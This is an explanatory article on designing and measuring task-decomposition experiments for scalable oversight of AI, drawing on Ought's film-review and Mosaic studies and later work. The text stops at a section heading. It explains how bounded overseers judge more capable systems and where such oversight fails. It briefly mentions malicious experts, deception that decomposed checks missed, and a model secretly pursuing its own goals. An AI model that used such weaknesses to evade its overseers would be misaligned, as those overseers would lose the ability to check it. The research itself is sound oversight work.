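# Designing and Measuring Task-Decomposition Experiments for AI Oversight Research

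## What a decomposition experiment tests

Factored cognition is the idea that many workers, human or AI, can solve a hard problem or check someone else's solution when each handles a small piece and none sees the whole problem. To test this idea in a decomposition experiment, researchers split a task into pieces, give each piece to a worker with limited time or reading material, combine the results by some rule, and compare the outcome with what one worker under the same limits achieves alone. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran a series of these experiments with human participants in 2018 and 2019. Later researchers studied the same question with language models.

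*Factored Cognition*, the introductory page for Ought's project, describes a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can look up facts and do some calculations, but they have far too little time to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Now the same person gets 100 assistants, who are copies with equal ability and 15 minutes each, but who run so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the second layer adds 10,000 workers and 2,500 hours of thinking, although nobody has worked for more than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which abilities people could build up this way, and which would stay out of reach however many layers they added.

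### Checking the work of someone who knows more

AI researchers are interested in decomposition as a way to supervise AI systems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the problem of scalable oversight roughly as whether an overseer with limited capacity can evaluate and steer a more capable system, using far fewer resources than the system does, even where the overseer could not reproduce its reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the quantity of output could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand. They also know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory uses a scalable oversight protocol in production, so experiments are still needed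 to show whether such protocols deserve trust.

Task decomposition is one family of proposals. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains it with the example of a patient considering laser eye surgery. One expert advises against the surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefit. Another recommends it because it pays for itself within ten years. The patient cannot tell who is right, cannot follow either expert's full reasoning, and would have to wait years to see the outcome. The patient also cannot assume good intentions, since the experts may care only about the reward for a winning answer.

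The patient can judge answers to some smaller questions, though, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on the subject discuss. Anyone can read ten posts and reward the expert whose list matches them. With that answer, and a similar one about the latest clinical trial, the patient can judge which of two longer lists of factors is better. With a sound list, the patient can compare surgery with glasses on each factor, and then use the comparison to judge the original "yes" and "no". In the version Ought had in mind for AI, a language model would supply both answers, and the judge's choice would be the model's training reward.

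Decomposition can apply to producing an answer or to checking one. Ought illustrated the difference with a question about the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation, workers divide up the search for nouns and assemble a list. In factored evaluation, they start from two answers, "dog" and "cat", and divide up the job of deciding which is better.

### Trees, floors and ceilings

The field's vocabulary comes largely from a talk that Ought gave in several places in spring 2018. A person opens a workspace that holds one question and can take notes, write a reply or ask subquestions. A different person takes up each subquestion in a fresh workspace, with the same options. Each workspace is a node in a tree, which runs from the root question at the top to pieces so small that nobody needs to divide them further. Depth is the number of layers below the root.

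Each node has a bounded worker, a person or model with a fixed limit on time, text or both. The talk suggested 15 minutes per workspace. In the 2019 experiments, a judge could read at most 650 characters. The only things the worker receives from the rest of the tree are the question and the replies to any subquestions. This isolation makes the task hard, but it is also meant to make the reasoning visible. If no one stays long enough to build a private understanding of the problem, all the reasoning that connects the nodes has to pass between them as recorded text, which researchers can inspect and models can learn to imitate.

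A decomposition experiment tests whether a tree of bounded workers does better than one bounded worker alone, and whether it comes close to a worker who has all the material. The lone bounded worker's accuracy is the floor, and the fully informed worker's accuracy is the ceiling. For example, if the floor were 55% and the ceiling 95%, a tree that reached 85% would close three quarters of the gap. A tree that reached 60% would beat the floor but still be of little use to an overseer.

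Decomposition experiments are meant to help people oversee AI systems that know more than anyone who could check them. In that situation, nobody knows enough to say whether the judge reached the right answer. Experimenters avoid this problem by withholding from the judge a text that an ordinary person can understand, so that the judge lacks the knowledge but someone else still has it.

Sandwiching is a related design. In the version described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who cannot reliably do the task or supervise the model without help, and that of experts, who can. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same measure, the gap between what weak supervisors and expert supervisors achieve. These two levels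 of performance correspond closely to the floor and ceiling, but a decomposition experiment does not need two kinds of people. The same reader can supply both the floor and the ceiling, depending on how much of the text the experimenter shows them.

Workers who follow simple rules can carry out any algorithm, as Ought pointed out in the same 2018 talk, so in one sense such a tree cannot fail in principle. It is less clear whether people who each see a fragment can come up with the right steps in the first place. Ought's example of a hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has solved dozens of easier problems and acquired a feel for the subject, and it is unclear how a chain of strangers with 15 minutes each would write that feel down.

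Decomposition can also drop the original question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a recent experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks identified the topic of a conversation but omitted the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### Ought's experiment on film reviews

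In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and colleagues. It reports a small factored evaluation experiment with an unusually explicit design. The judges had to decide, without seeing a film review, whether a claim about it was true.

For each trial, the researchers picked a review by the film critic Roger Ebert at random. An expert, in this case an Ought employee, read the whole review and wrote a root claim that the expert was at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert read the same review and attached rebuttal quotes, which might show that the review does not support a claim or that the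 first expert had taken a quote out of context. Both experts had to quote accurately, and the second could respond only with quotes.

Each judge then saw only one step of the argument and gave a probability with a written explanation. (In AI debate, a related proposal, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before picking a winner.) Ought collected at least four judgments for every step of the trees it analysed. A claim counted as true only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

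The researchers wrote 51 claims about 51 reviews and prepared each claim in three versions.

| Version | What a judge sees | Steps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | The root claim and nothing else | 1 |
| Depth 1 | The root claim, up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttal quotes | 1 |
| Depth 2 | Either the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, or one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals | 4.2 on average |

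One of the claims, slightly simplified, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the whole world even though China had banned the film. At depth 0, a judge sees only this claim and must guess. At depth 1, the judge also gets a few short quotes for and against it.

At depth 2 the claim rests on four subclaims: that the reviewer stresses the film's political message about Chinese history, stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. This makes five steps. For the top step, a judge assumes that all four subclaims are true and estimates how likely the root claim is to be true. For each of the other four, a judge reads one subclaim with its quotes and answers "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?"

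The root claim is false. The reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history would find an audience, and the politics had little to do with it. Even if all four subclaims were true, the argument would fail at the top step, because the fourth is about the film and the root claim is about its political statement. A careful judge could notice this jump without having read the review. The second expert, who had read it, was in a worse position than one might expect, because the review contains no sentence about a gap in someone else's argument.

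Steps that rely on quotes can mislead because the quotes leave out context, and a short rebuttal may not have room to supply it. To support the claim that a film features a group of high-school activists, the first expert quoted "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". On their own, these quotes suggest teenagers. A reader of the full review would gather from scattered remarks, such as a mention that one of the group has finished college, that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. But a full review may run to 5,000 characters, and the rebuttal was limited to 200.

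Depth 0 shows how well judges do with only guesswork and general knowledge. Depth 1 is closer to a true floor, because it gives one bounded worker the best evidence an expert could fit into the space. Only depth 2 divides the judging among several workers, so the comparison between depths 1 and 2 bears most directly on decomposition. That comparison is imperfect because judges of the top step at depth 2 could see up to 600 characters, while judges at depth 1 could see only 400. Ought took the first expert's verdict as the correct answer, which puts the ceiling at 100% by definition. It could have measured the ceiling instead by having a group of independent readers judge with the whole review.

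### A short history

By July 2018 Ought had tried its first web app, Mosaic, only informally and with one user at a time. It ran its first group trials towards the end of that year. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Ought also ran a project called Relay, in which each person worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and passed their notes to the next. In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, partly because the trees for producing answers grew too large. It ended the evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, which Ought described as an implementation of factored cognition.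 In 2022 it published a tutorial on programs that break a task into many calls to a language model. Other groups also replaced human workers with language models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* lists works including recursive summarisation of long texts by Wu and colleagues in 2021, question decomposition by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in 2023, and a study of factored cognition by Sandoval and Rushing in 2025.

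### Exploratory and confirmatory experiments

Researchers run exploratory experiments to improve their method and find out what is worth testing. In a confirmatory experiment, they fix both the claim and the rules for testing it beforehand, so that the result can count against the claim. Ought described its 2018 sessions as exploratory and wrote that they did not aim at "substantial evidence for or against the promise of factored cognition".

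Ought had good reasons for this. The design kept changing. For instance, participants had 90 seconds per workspace in most sessions, until Ought concluded that the rush made the problem harder than necessary and became more hopeful about limits on text. Failures were also hard to interpret. A reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least an hour or two, but sessions lasted only an hour, so an unfinished tree did not show whether decomposition would have worked with more time. In Relay, some participants could not have solved the puzzles even alone, so an unsolved puzzle could have resulted from dividing the work or from a lack of programming skill. Ought did suggest that its regular participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, and added that these sessions had probably not reached the hard core of the problem.

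The 2020 review experiment was much tidier, but Ought still called its analysis exploratory. The same employees wrote both the claims and the arguments for them, and they knew the purpose of the study. The instructions to judges changed slightly during data collection, and some steps received more judgments than others. Most seriously, the researchers decided after seeing the data how to combine the judges' probabilities for a step and how high the combined figure had to be for the step to pass. An analyst who can adjust both settings can try many pairs and report one that happens to fit these particular reviews, so the experiment's accuracy figures need to be interpreted cautiously.

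Ought advised pre-registering the next attempt, that is, writing down the design and the analysis before collecting any data. For the review experiment, this would mean writing the claims separately from the arguments and deciding in advance on the instructions, the number of judgments per step, the rule for combining them and the comparison that will determine the result. Pre-registration would have made little sense in 2018, because a study registered that autumn would have committed Ought to the 90-second limit just before it learned to prefer a different one.

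## Choosing tasks whose answers can be checked

Researchers have to pick a task before they can register an analysis plan, and most of what an experiment can show depends on that choice. Someone has to know the right answers independently of the decomposition tree, or the experimenters will end up grading the tree against its own output. The floor has to be well below the ceiling. The task also has to require more material than one worker is allowed to see, because otherwise a single worker could do all of it without dividing it.

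An experiment needs more questions when the gap between floor and ceiling is smaller. If the floor is 55% and the ceiling is 95%, a tree that closes half the gap scores 75%. Telling 75% from 55% takes about 85 questions per condition, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the floor is 75% and the ceiling is 85%, a tree that closes half the gap scores 80%, and the same test needs about 1,090 questions per condition. For comparison, Ought's film-review experiment analysed 49 claims.

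A short trial by hand can show whether a task has any room for improvement. Ought (2018) describes a project that tried to use people's quick judgments about politics and numerical estimates to predict their considered ones. After one member of the team had put in about 400 hours, two of the researchers made the predictions themselves. They found it very hard and did about as well as a simple statistical model, which suggests the data held few patterns for a better method to find.

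### Reading with the text withheld

Ought mostly created the gap between floor and ceiling by withholding a text, and some kinds of text suit this better than others.

The SAT passages that Ought used in 2018 come with an answer key from professional test writers. However, in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, college undergraduates scored well above chance without seeing the passages, presumably by using general knowledge and hints in the wording of the options. Students with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better, and questions that are normally hard tended to be hard without the passage too. A tree working on SAT questions could therefore beat chance even if passing subquestions around contributed nothing. Experimenters have to measure this baseline by giving the same questions, without the passages, to people like those in the tree.

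Judges' accuracy without evidence can be closer to chance if the claims are written for the experiment. When Ought asked judges to rate its film-review claims without any evidence, the median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. In a forced choice between true and false, the judges got 20 of 51 claims right, which is no better than chance.

Reviews also test whether a tree can pick up a meaning spread over a whole passage, which multiple-choice questions often don't test. One review in Ought's data spends a paragraph on a woman named Ruth, who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph is favourable to the film, but no single sentence gives much evidence of that, so an expert limited to 200 characters of quotes would struggle to support the true claim that the reviewer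 liked the film. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better but did not test this.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game that used music reviews from the online magazine Pitchfork. The judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of an album, choosing between the answers of an honest expert and a malicious one. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which a different judge chose between two answers. Nobody could misquote the review or lie about where a quote appeared in it. Counting the honest expert's answer as correct gives the experiment a simple answer key, but the key is only as reliable as that expert's reading of the review.

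Ought also found that many of the players' strategies for asking questions were too specific to the game's rules and the Pitchfork reviews, when it wanted strategies that would work on open-ended questions in general. A high success rate on music reviews might therefore have been weak evidence of success on other tasks. Ought had already concluded from its earlier prediction project that lessons from substitute tasks may not carry over to the setting that matters. One precaution is to hold back a second kind of text, such as court judgments, and test the strategies on it only once they are final.

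Film and music reviews are also short enough to read in a few minutes, so many workers are needed only because of the experimenters' rules. Ought hoped eventually to test claims about whole collections of books. QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long texts, is a step toward that, but a high ceiling is harder to get with longer texts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions from its hard subset to people recruited online. Individuals got 51.5% of the test questions right, and a majority vote among them got 61.1%. GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, got 80.6%. Using those participants as the fully informed readers would set the ceiling at 52% or 61%, which leaves little room for a tree to show gains. More careful readers might do much better on the same questions.

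### Puzzles and chains of facts

Answers were easy to check in Relay, Ought's project on programming puzzles, because a computer can run the finished program. But a puzzle's statement is usually short enough for every worker to read, so workers are limited mainly by time. The puzzles therefore test whether workers can hand over half-finished reasoning in their notes, which has little to do with judging a long document that nobody on the team has read in full. Programming skill also limits how well a team can do, so it helps to give each participant similar puzzles with ample time beforehand and keep only the people who can solve them.

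Multi-hop questions require a chain of facts. One question in Complex Web Questions, a dataset that Ought used in 2019, is which role in *Finding Nemo* belongs to the actress who also played Martha Alston. A worker has to identify the actress and then find her part in the film. Such questions split naturally into subquestions, and their short answers are easy to compare with a key. Ought built a system on the language model GPT-2 that split the questions, searched Google for each part and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

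FRAMES and MuSiQue are newer collections of this kind. FRAMES was introduced as a test for systems that look up documents before answering, and MuSiQue's questions are built by linking simpler ones together. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses FRAMES and the four-link questions from MuSiQue to compare one language model working alone with several working together. The paper's printed prompts contain the question and no documents, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

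If a model never learned one of the facts needed to answer a question, dividing the work into steps will not supply it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, failed on 714 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions both when it worked alone and when it worked as a sequence of separate steps. The correct answer appeared in its reasoning on only about 3% of those 714. These questions, 61% of the set, therefore provide very little evidence about which arrangement is better.

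The worker at each step also received the original question, the full plan and the results of earlier steps. The comparison therefore tests dividing only the reasoning, whereas factored cognition also divides the information. An experimenter could test factored cognition with the same questions by attaching the relevant documents and giving each worker only one document.

Estimation questions split up even more neatly, but often nobody knows the answer. Ought collected some, such as how many cells an adult frog of a particular species has. The natural way to split this question is to divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Ought had no cell count to compare with, so it measured how often a language model's steps matched the steps people had written, which was 15% of the time. A different but equally good decomposition would have scored badly on this measure.

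### Errors in the answer key

Even a task with a definite answer can have a bad answer key. In the film-review experiment, the key was the opinion of the expert who wrote each claim. Ought later reviewed the cases where the judges' verdict, under one rule for combining their judgments, disagreed with the expert. Nine claims the expert considered false had passed, and twelve the expert considered true had failed.

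Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims, subclaims and quotes contributed substantially to eight of the twelve failures on true claims. In five cases the truth of the root claim was ambiguous. In six, the evidence in the review was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small tree, as with the story of Ruth. These categories overlap, but Ought listed the trees in each, so the overlap can be counted. An expert mistake or an ambiguous root claim played a part in ten of the twelve failures. Ambiguous or indirect evidence was the only listed cause for one tree, and one tree is not listed under any cause.

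When an expert breaks an argument into subclaims badly or chooses poor quotes, the failure counts against the method as Ought tried it, because any system like this needs someone to do that work. An ambiguous root claim, however, is a fault in the test. If the review does not settle whether the claim is true, a judge who disagrees with the expert may not have made a mistake. Three of the nine false claims that passed had the same fault, since they were not necessarily false. Altogether, the answer key was doubtful in eight of the 21 errors.

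Excluding those eight trees would lower the error rate from 21 in 49 (43%) to 13 in 41 (32%), but it would make the trees look more accurate than they are. Ought looked for doubtful claims only among the errors, and some of the correct verdicts may rest on equally doubtful claims on which the judges happened to agree with the expert. Reviewers should check every claim, preferably before the judges start and in any case without knowing the verdicts.

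Another problem was that Ought had instructed the experts to choose claims that trees of depth 2 would support best, so a claim that needed a deeper tree had little chance of being included. Most of the claims stayed close to what the reviews literally said. Ought thought its mediocre results made it unlikely that the experts had chosen especially convenient claims. This is weak evidence, because judges who disagreed as much as these did could produce mediocre results on convenient claims too.

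As a remedy, Ought proposed sampling the claims independently of the trees. In practice, one group of readers could write claims about the reviews without knowing anything about trees or depth. The experimenters would draw a random sample, and several other people would read each review in full and rate the claims. Only then would experts receive the surviving claims and try to argue for them. If an expert cannot fit an argument into two layers, the results should include that failure. The ratings would also provide a measured upper limit on performance in the experiment.

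Dropping every disputed claim makes the test easier and less like the questions that overseers will face, because readers will agree most easily about plain, literal claims. Experimenters should at least report how many claims they dropped. Ought pointed out another possible bias that independent sampling doesn't remove, which is that untrained experts may argue less well for false claims than for true ones. Judges would then spot the false claims easily, and the tree would look more accurate than it would be against a skilled deceiver.

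For a first experiment, it may be better to choose a task whose answer key is beyond dispute. Ought's judges varied so widely that Ought suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

### Benchmarks that become too easy

A task with a good answer key can stop being useful when models improve. Xu and colleagues collected answers to 300 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, but left them out of their main analysis because GPT-5-mini scored 98.3%. That is three errors on the 180 test questions, too few for any method of combining people and models to show a worthwhile improvement. The other datasets left more room for improvement.

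| Dataset | Human raters, majority vote | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY, hard subset (long texts) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% |

GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and the stronger models of late 2026 will leave less room for improvement on most of these benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam was too hard for this study, since neither the raters nor the model knew enough to serve as an informed reader. Published scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a benchmark suits an experiment. Researchers need to run a pilot shortly before the experiment, with the model they intend to use.

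Using a weaker model can restore a gap. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, switched from GPT-5-nano to the older GPT-4.1-nano because GPT-5-nano was close to perfect on a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, and partly because its output format caused trouble. The older model scored about 44% on the full set, or 84% when it reasoned step by step. Decomposition experiments need limited workers, so a weaker model is often a reasonable choice, but the findings may not hold for stronger models.

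Tasks that withhold a text, such as a review, should stay useful for longer as models improve, because even a more capable model has no access to the withheld text unless that text was in its training data.

Another worry is that a model scores well because it has seen the benchmark's questions before. Tran and Kiela checked for this by rewording the MuSiQue questions in two ways. For the light version, a simple program replaced common phrases, such as "When was" with "At what time was". For the deep version, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each question completely, with instructions to keep its meaning, answer and chain of facts. The researchers then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, with limits of 1,000 and 2,000 thinking tokens, the units of text that a model produces while reasoning. Each cell below gives the accuracy of one model working alone, then that of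 a sequence of workers.

| Model and limit | Original | Light rewording | Deep rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000 | 33.1% / 28.7% | 32.6% / 27.8% | 35.8% / 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,000 | 33.4% / 28.3% | 32.9% / 28.9% | 34.8% / 30.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, 1,000 | 26.0% / 22.9% | 24.9% / 22.4% | 26.8% / 22.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, 2,000 | 27.1% / 22.9% | 26.4% / 20.4% | 27.2% / 23.6% |

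Light rewording, which swaps a few phrases, slightly lowered the single model's accuracy in all four rows. Deep rewording, which rewrites the whole question, raised it in all four, most clearly for Gemini. These results do not fit well with Tran and Kiela's conclusion that models may have memorised the original questions. If a model had memorised the questions and their answers, deep rewording should have lowered its accuracy more than light rewording did.

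A simpler explanation is that questions assembled from parts are awkward to read, and the rewriting made them clearer. Gemini also did the rewriting, so it may have phrased the questions in a way that suits it or added some of its own knowledge, for instance by naming a person the original only described. Most of the changes are also small enough to be noise. The comparison between the two arrangements was more consistent, with the single model ahead in all twelve cells by 2.5 to 6 points.

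### Questions on which experts disagree

Reviews and factual questions have answers that somebody can settle. Many questions for which people want AI oversight do not. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss what this means for decomposition. They call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for a good answer, so that reasonable experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Even when experts agree on those tasks, their agreement does not produce a reliable answer key. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists accepted, on little evidence, that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether.

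According to Bowkis and colleagues, most existing proposals for oversight by decomposition assume that one person can judge each subtask correctly. Their example of a subtask is deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether a future model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts would probably disagree about that even when it is separated from the larger question. Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition remains useful as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the whole, and they consider it an open question how often this is true.

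That condition may be too weak. Suppose people judge the whole question correctly 70% of the time, and a tree replaces it with five subtasks, each of which they judge correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five judgments will be correct only 59% of the time. A tree that depends on every subtask can therefore do worse than a person judging the whole question, even though each subtask is easier. Experimenters need to test how well people judge both the whole question and the parts.

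Researchers need questions that are hard to judge but have a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. One is a task that experts in a field can judge easily and outsiders cannot, which is the idea behind sandwiching. The other is a finished research project whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. Such projects involve real judgment, but the supply keeps shrinking because each new model is trained on more recent data. Bowkis and colleagues propose using weaker models with earlier training data to get more of them. Published results can also be wrong, so they need checking too.

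### Scoring with experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert knows the answer, but each can rule out some possibilities. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient and still be sure that it is not a heart condition. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgments. Their method needs multiple-choice questions with K options and one expert responsible for each option. For each question, the experimenter picks one of the K experts at random and asks whether that expert's option is the right answer. If the expert says yes, the experimenter knows the answer, and if not, the experimenter can rule out that option.

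Take only the questions where the expert said no, and let q be the share of them on which the system chose the excluded option. A correct answer never coincides with an excluded option, assuming that the experts make no mistakes. When the system is wrong, it has chosen one of the K - 1 wrong options. The random choice of expert means that each wrong option is equally likely to be the excluded one, so the chance that the system picked that very option is 1/(K - 1). The share q is therefore the system's error rate divided by K - 1:

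q = (1 - accuracy) / (K - 1)

Rearranging gives the estimate:

accuracy = 1 - (K - 1)q

With four options and q = 0.08, the estimated accuracy is 1 - 3 × 0.08 = 0.76. This is lower than the 92% of the system's answers that the experts did not exclude, because they exclude only one in three wrong answers.

An excluded option gives less information than a known answer, so the method needs more questions. Yin and colleagues calculate that matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K - 2)/accuracy times as many questions, where K is the number of options. For four options and 76% accuracy, the factor is about 3.6. With 300 excluded options, the standard error of the estimate would be 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 300 known answers. The factor is much larger when there are many options and the system is weak, reaching 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

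The questions on which the expert said yes can also be used. With four options each, 400 questions would yield on average 100 known answers and 300 excluded options. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two groups, giving more weight to the more precise one. In this example, that would reduce the standard error to about 3.2 points.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on benchmarks with known answers, so they could compare its estimates with the true scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the average estimate from 300 excluded options was 77.0%, against 78.0% on the full dataset. The average came from three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The researchers generated the excluded options from the answer keys, so the tests confirm the algebra but do not show how accurately real specialists would rule answers out.

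Mistakes by the experts would matter because the formula multiplies them. In the example with four options, suppose that 2% of the excluded options are the right answer. Then q rises from 0.08 to about 0.094, and the estimate falls from 76% to 72%. The random choice of expert also matters. If experts could decline to answer when unsure, they would mostly rule out implausible options, while the system's errors would tend to fall on plausible ones. In the extreme case, the system would never pick an excluded option, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

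## Limiting what each worker can read, write and spend

To keep one worker from doing the whole task alone, experimenters can cap each worker's time, the amount of text they read and write, the number of questions they may ask, or the budget they divide among subquestions. Each cap prevents only some ways of solving the problem alone, and workers tend to find the others.

### Time, and the Mosaic sessions

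A time limit is easy to enforce, since the software can close the workspace when time is up. It restricts how long one person can think, which is why Ought suggested 15 minutes per workspace.

A time limit is a poor way to restrict how much of a text a worker reads. At 240 words a minute, a person reads more than 20,000 characters in 15 minutes. The film reviews in Ought's 2020 experiment could run to 5,000 characters, so a judge with 15 minutes could have read one four times. In 90 seconds the same reader would cover about 2,000 characters and a fast reader considerably more, so the same limit gives different people different amounts of information. Time limits are even less suitable for language models, because their speed depends heavily on the hardware.

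Ought learned about time limits mainly from its seven Mosaic sessions in late 2018. Participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace, and only the last session had no time limit. They came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, and spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy.

Participants saw one workspace at a time. A scheduler in the app spread them evenly over the top-level questions, kept two people from working in the same workspace, and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone went back to the question above them. Ought had planned for a human manager to do this job, but it was harder than expected. In the second session, the group worked on five SAT questions and produced five trees. Participants also met in a chat to compare strategies and complain about problems.

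In early trials, Ought also asked participants to limit themselves, for instance by leaving some of their time unused or opening only a few of the linked texts. It later dropped these requests to simplify participation and let people do whatever the app allowed. Relying on the app's limits also makes a better experiment, because they apply equally to everyone, including less conscientious participants who might ignore a request.

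The 90-second limit forced people to divide the work, but a wrong answer could come from haste as easily as from decomposition. The SAT questions also took at least twelve times as long as they take one person, which Ought attributed to overhead. Every worker has to read the question and the replies from scratch, and has to write down what a lone reader would remember. Six 90-second turns take nine minutes, which is enough for one person to split a question into four parts, four people to answer them and one person to combine the answers. Adding a second layer of subquestions takes longer than the five to ten minutes that one person needs.

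In the hour available, the groups solved just a few of the questions they attempted. Ought responded by adding oracles, participants with the full text and no budget who answer the less informative subquestions directly. The kind of text limit that it came to prefer would let each worker read at most 400 characters and write at most 400. (Relay kept its ten-minute clock.)

### Characters in and out

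Four hundred characters is about 70 words, or one short paragraph. A limit on text directly controls how much of the material any one worker has seen, which is what the experimenter cares about. Workers can take as long as they need, so mistakes can't be blamed on haste. The same limit works equally well for people and language models, and the software can record exactly what each worker had on the screen.

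Text limits don't restrict how much workers think. Given the same 400 characters, a worker who spends an hour can draw inferences that one with 90 seconds would miss. Experimenters who care about effort also need a generous time limit, if only to stop the slowest workers from delaying the rest of the tree.

Workers can respond to a text limit by packing more meaning into each character. Ought wanted a persistent group that could build up expertise, and a group that works together for weeks could develop abbreviations that carry several times as much meaning per character as plain English. Such shorthand makes the tree more capable but makes the record harder for outsiders to read, which defeats part of the purpose of isolating workers. A cap on words would be harder to evade with abbreviations, although workers could still agree on code words.

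Pointers create a larger loophole. In Ought's design, these are references to other messages that a worker can include in a message. They let a worker ask "Why did the protagonist crash the car in book X" even though the book is too long to include in the question. The worker sends the question with a pointer to the book, and the recipient can pass parts of the book on to others without reading it. But if opening pointers doesn't count toward the reading limit, a worker can open one after another until they have read the whole text. The limit therefore has to count everything the worker opens, as well as the text they were given at the start.

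Even apart from the experiment, Ought saw reason to keep messages short, because short messages are easier for a machine to learn to imitate and, in the long run, reduce one class of potential security vulnerabilities. It still expected the right length to be at least slightly more than the sentence or two in its examples.

### How many workers a limit requires

Suppose a group has to answer a question about a film review of 5,000 characters. Each worker can read 400 characters and write a report of 100. If the question takes up no space, 13 workers can read the review between them, since 5,000 divided by 400 is 12.5. Their reports come to 1,300 characters, which four more workers can read. Their four reports total 400 characters, so one last worker can read them all and answer. The tree has 18 workers in three layers.

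But workers need to know the question to tell what to report. If the question takes up 100 of the 400 characters, each worker has room for only 300 characters of the review, or three reports. It then takes 17 workers to read the review, six to read their reports, two to read the next reports and one to finish, a total of 26 workers in four layers. A longer question makes the tree larger still.

| Layer | Question takes no space | Question takes 100 characters | Question takes 200 characters |
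|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the review | 13 | 17 | 25 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Fourth | | 1 | 4 |
| Fifth | | | 2 |
| Sixth | | | 1 |
| Total workers | 18 | 26 | 52 |

With a 400-character limit, a question longer than 200 characters leaves a worker room for only one report, so no one can combine reports and the tree never ends. Experimenters should therefore pilot their limits with the longest question they intend to ask.

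The extra workers don't get more of the review to the last worker, who reads 400 characters of reports in the tree of 18 and only 200, or 4% of the review's length, in the tree of 26. Meaning that depends on a whole passage is likely to be lost. The paragraph about Ruth, the nursing-home worker from one of the reviews in Ought's data, is about 750 characters. At 300 characters per reader, it is split among at least three people, one of whom might see only a traffic jam and another only a conversation in a bar. None of them has much reason to report that the critic liked the film.

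Tran and Kiela describe this loss in general terms. Let C be everything a single worker could read, M the messages that other workers write on the basis of C, and Y the correct answer. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then says:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The messages M come only from C, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than C does, and an ideal reader of C will do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Tran and Kiela expect divided systems to match the single worker when that worker makes poor use of a long or noisy text, or when the divided system uses more computation.

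In a decomposition experiment, the theorem implies that the ceiling, a fully informed reader, does at least as well as the tree, provided that reader is a good one. It doesn't imply this for the floor, a lone bounded worker who reads only 400 characters of C. A tree whose readers cover the whole review can easily have more information than that worker.

### Six questions and two experts

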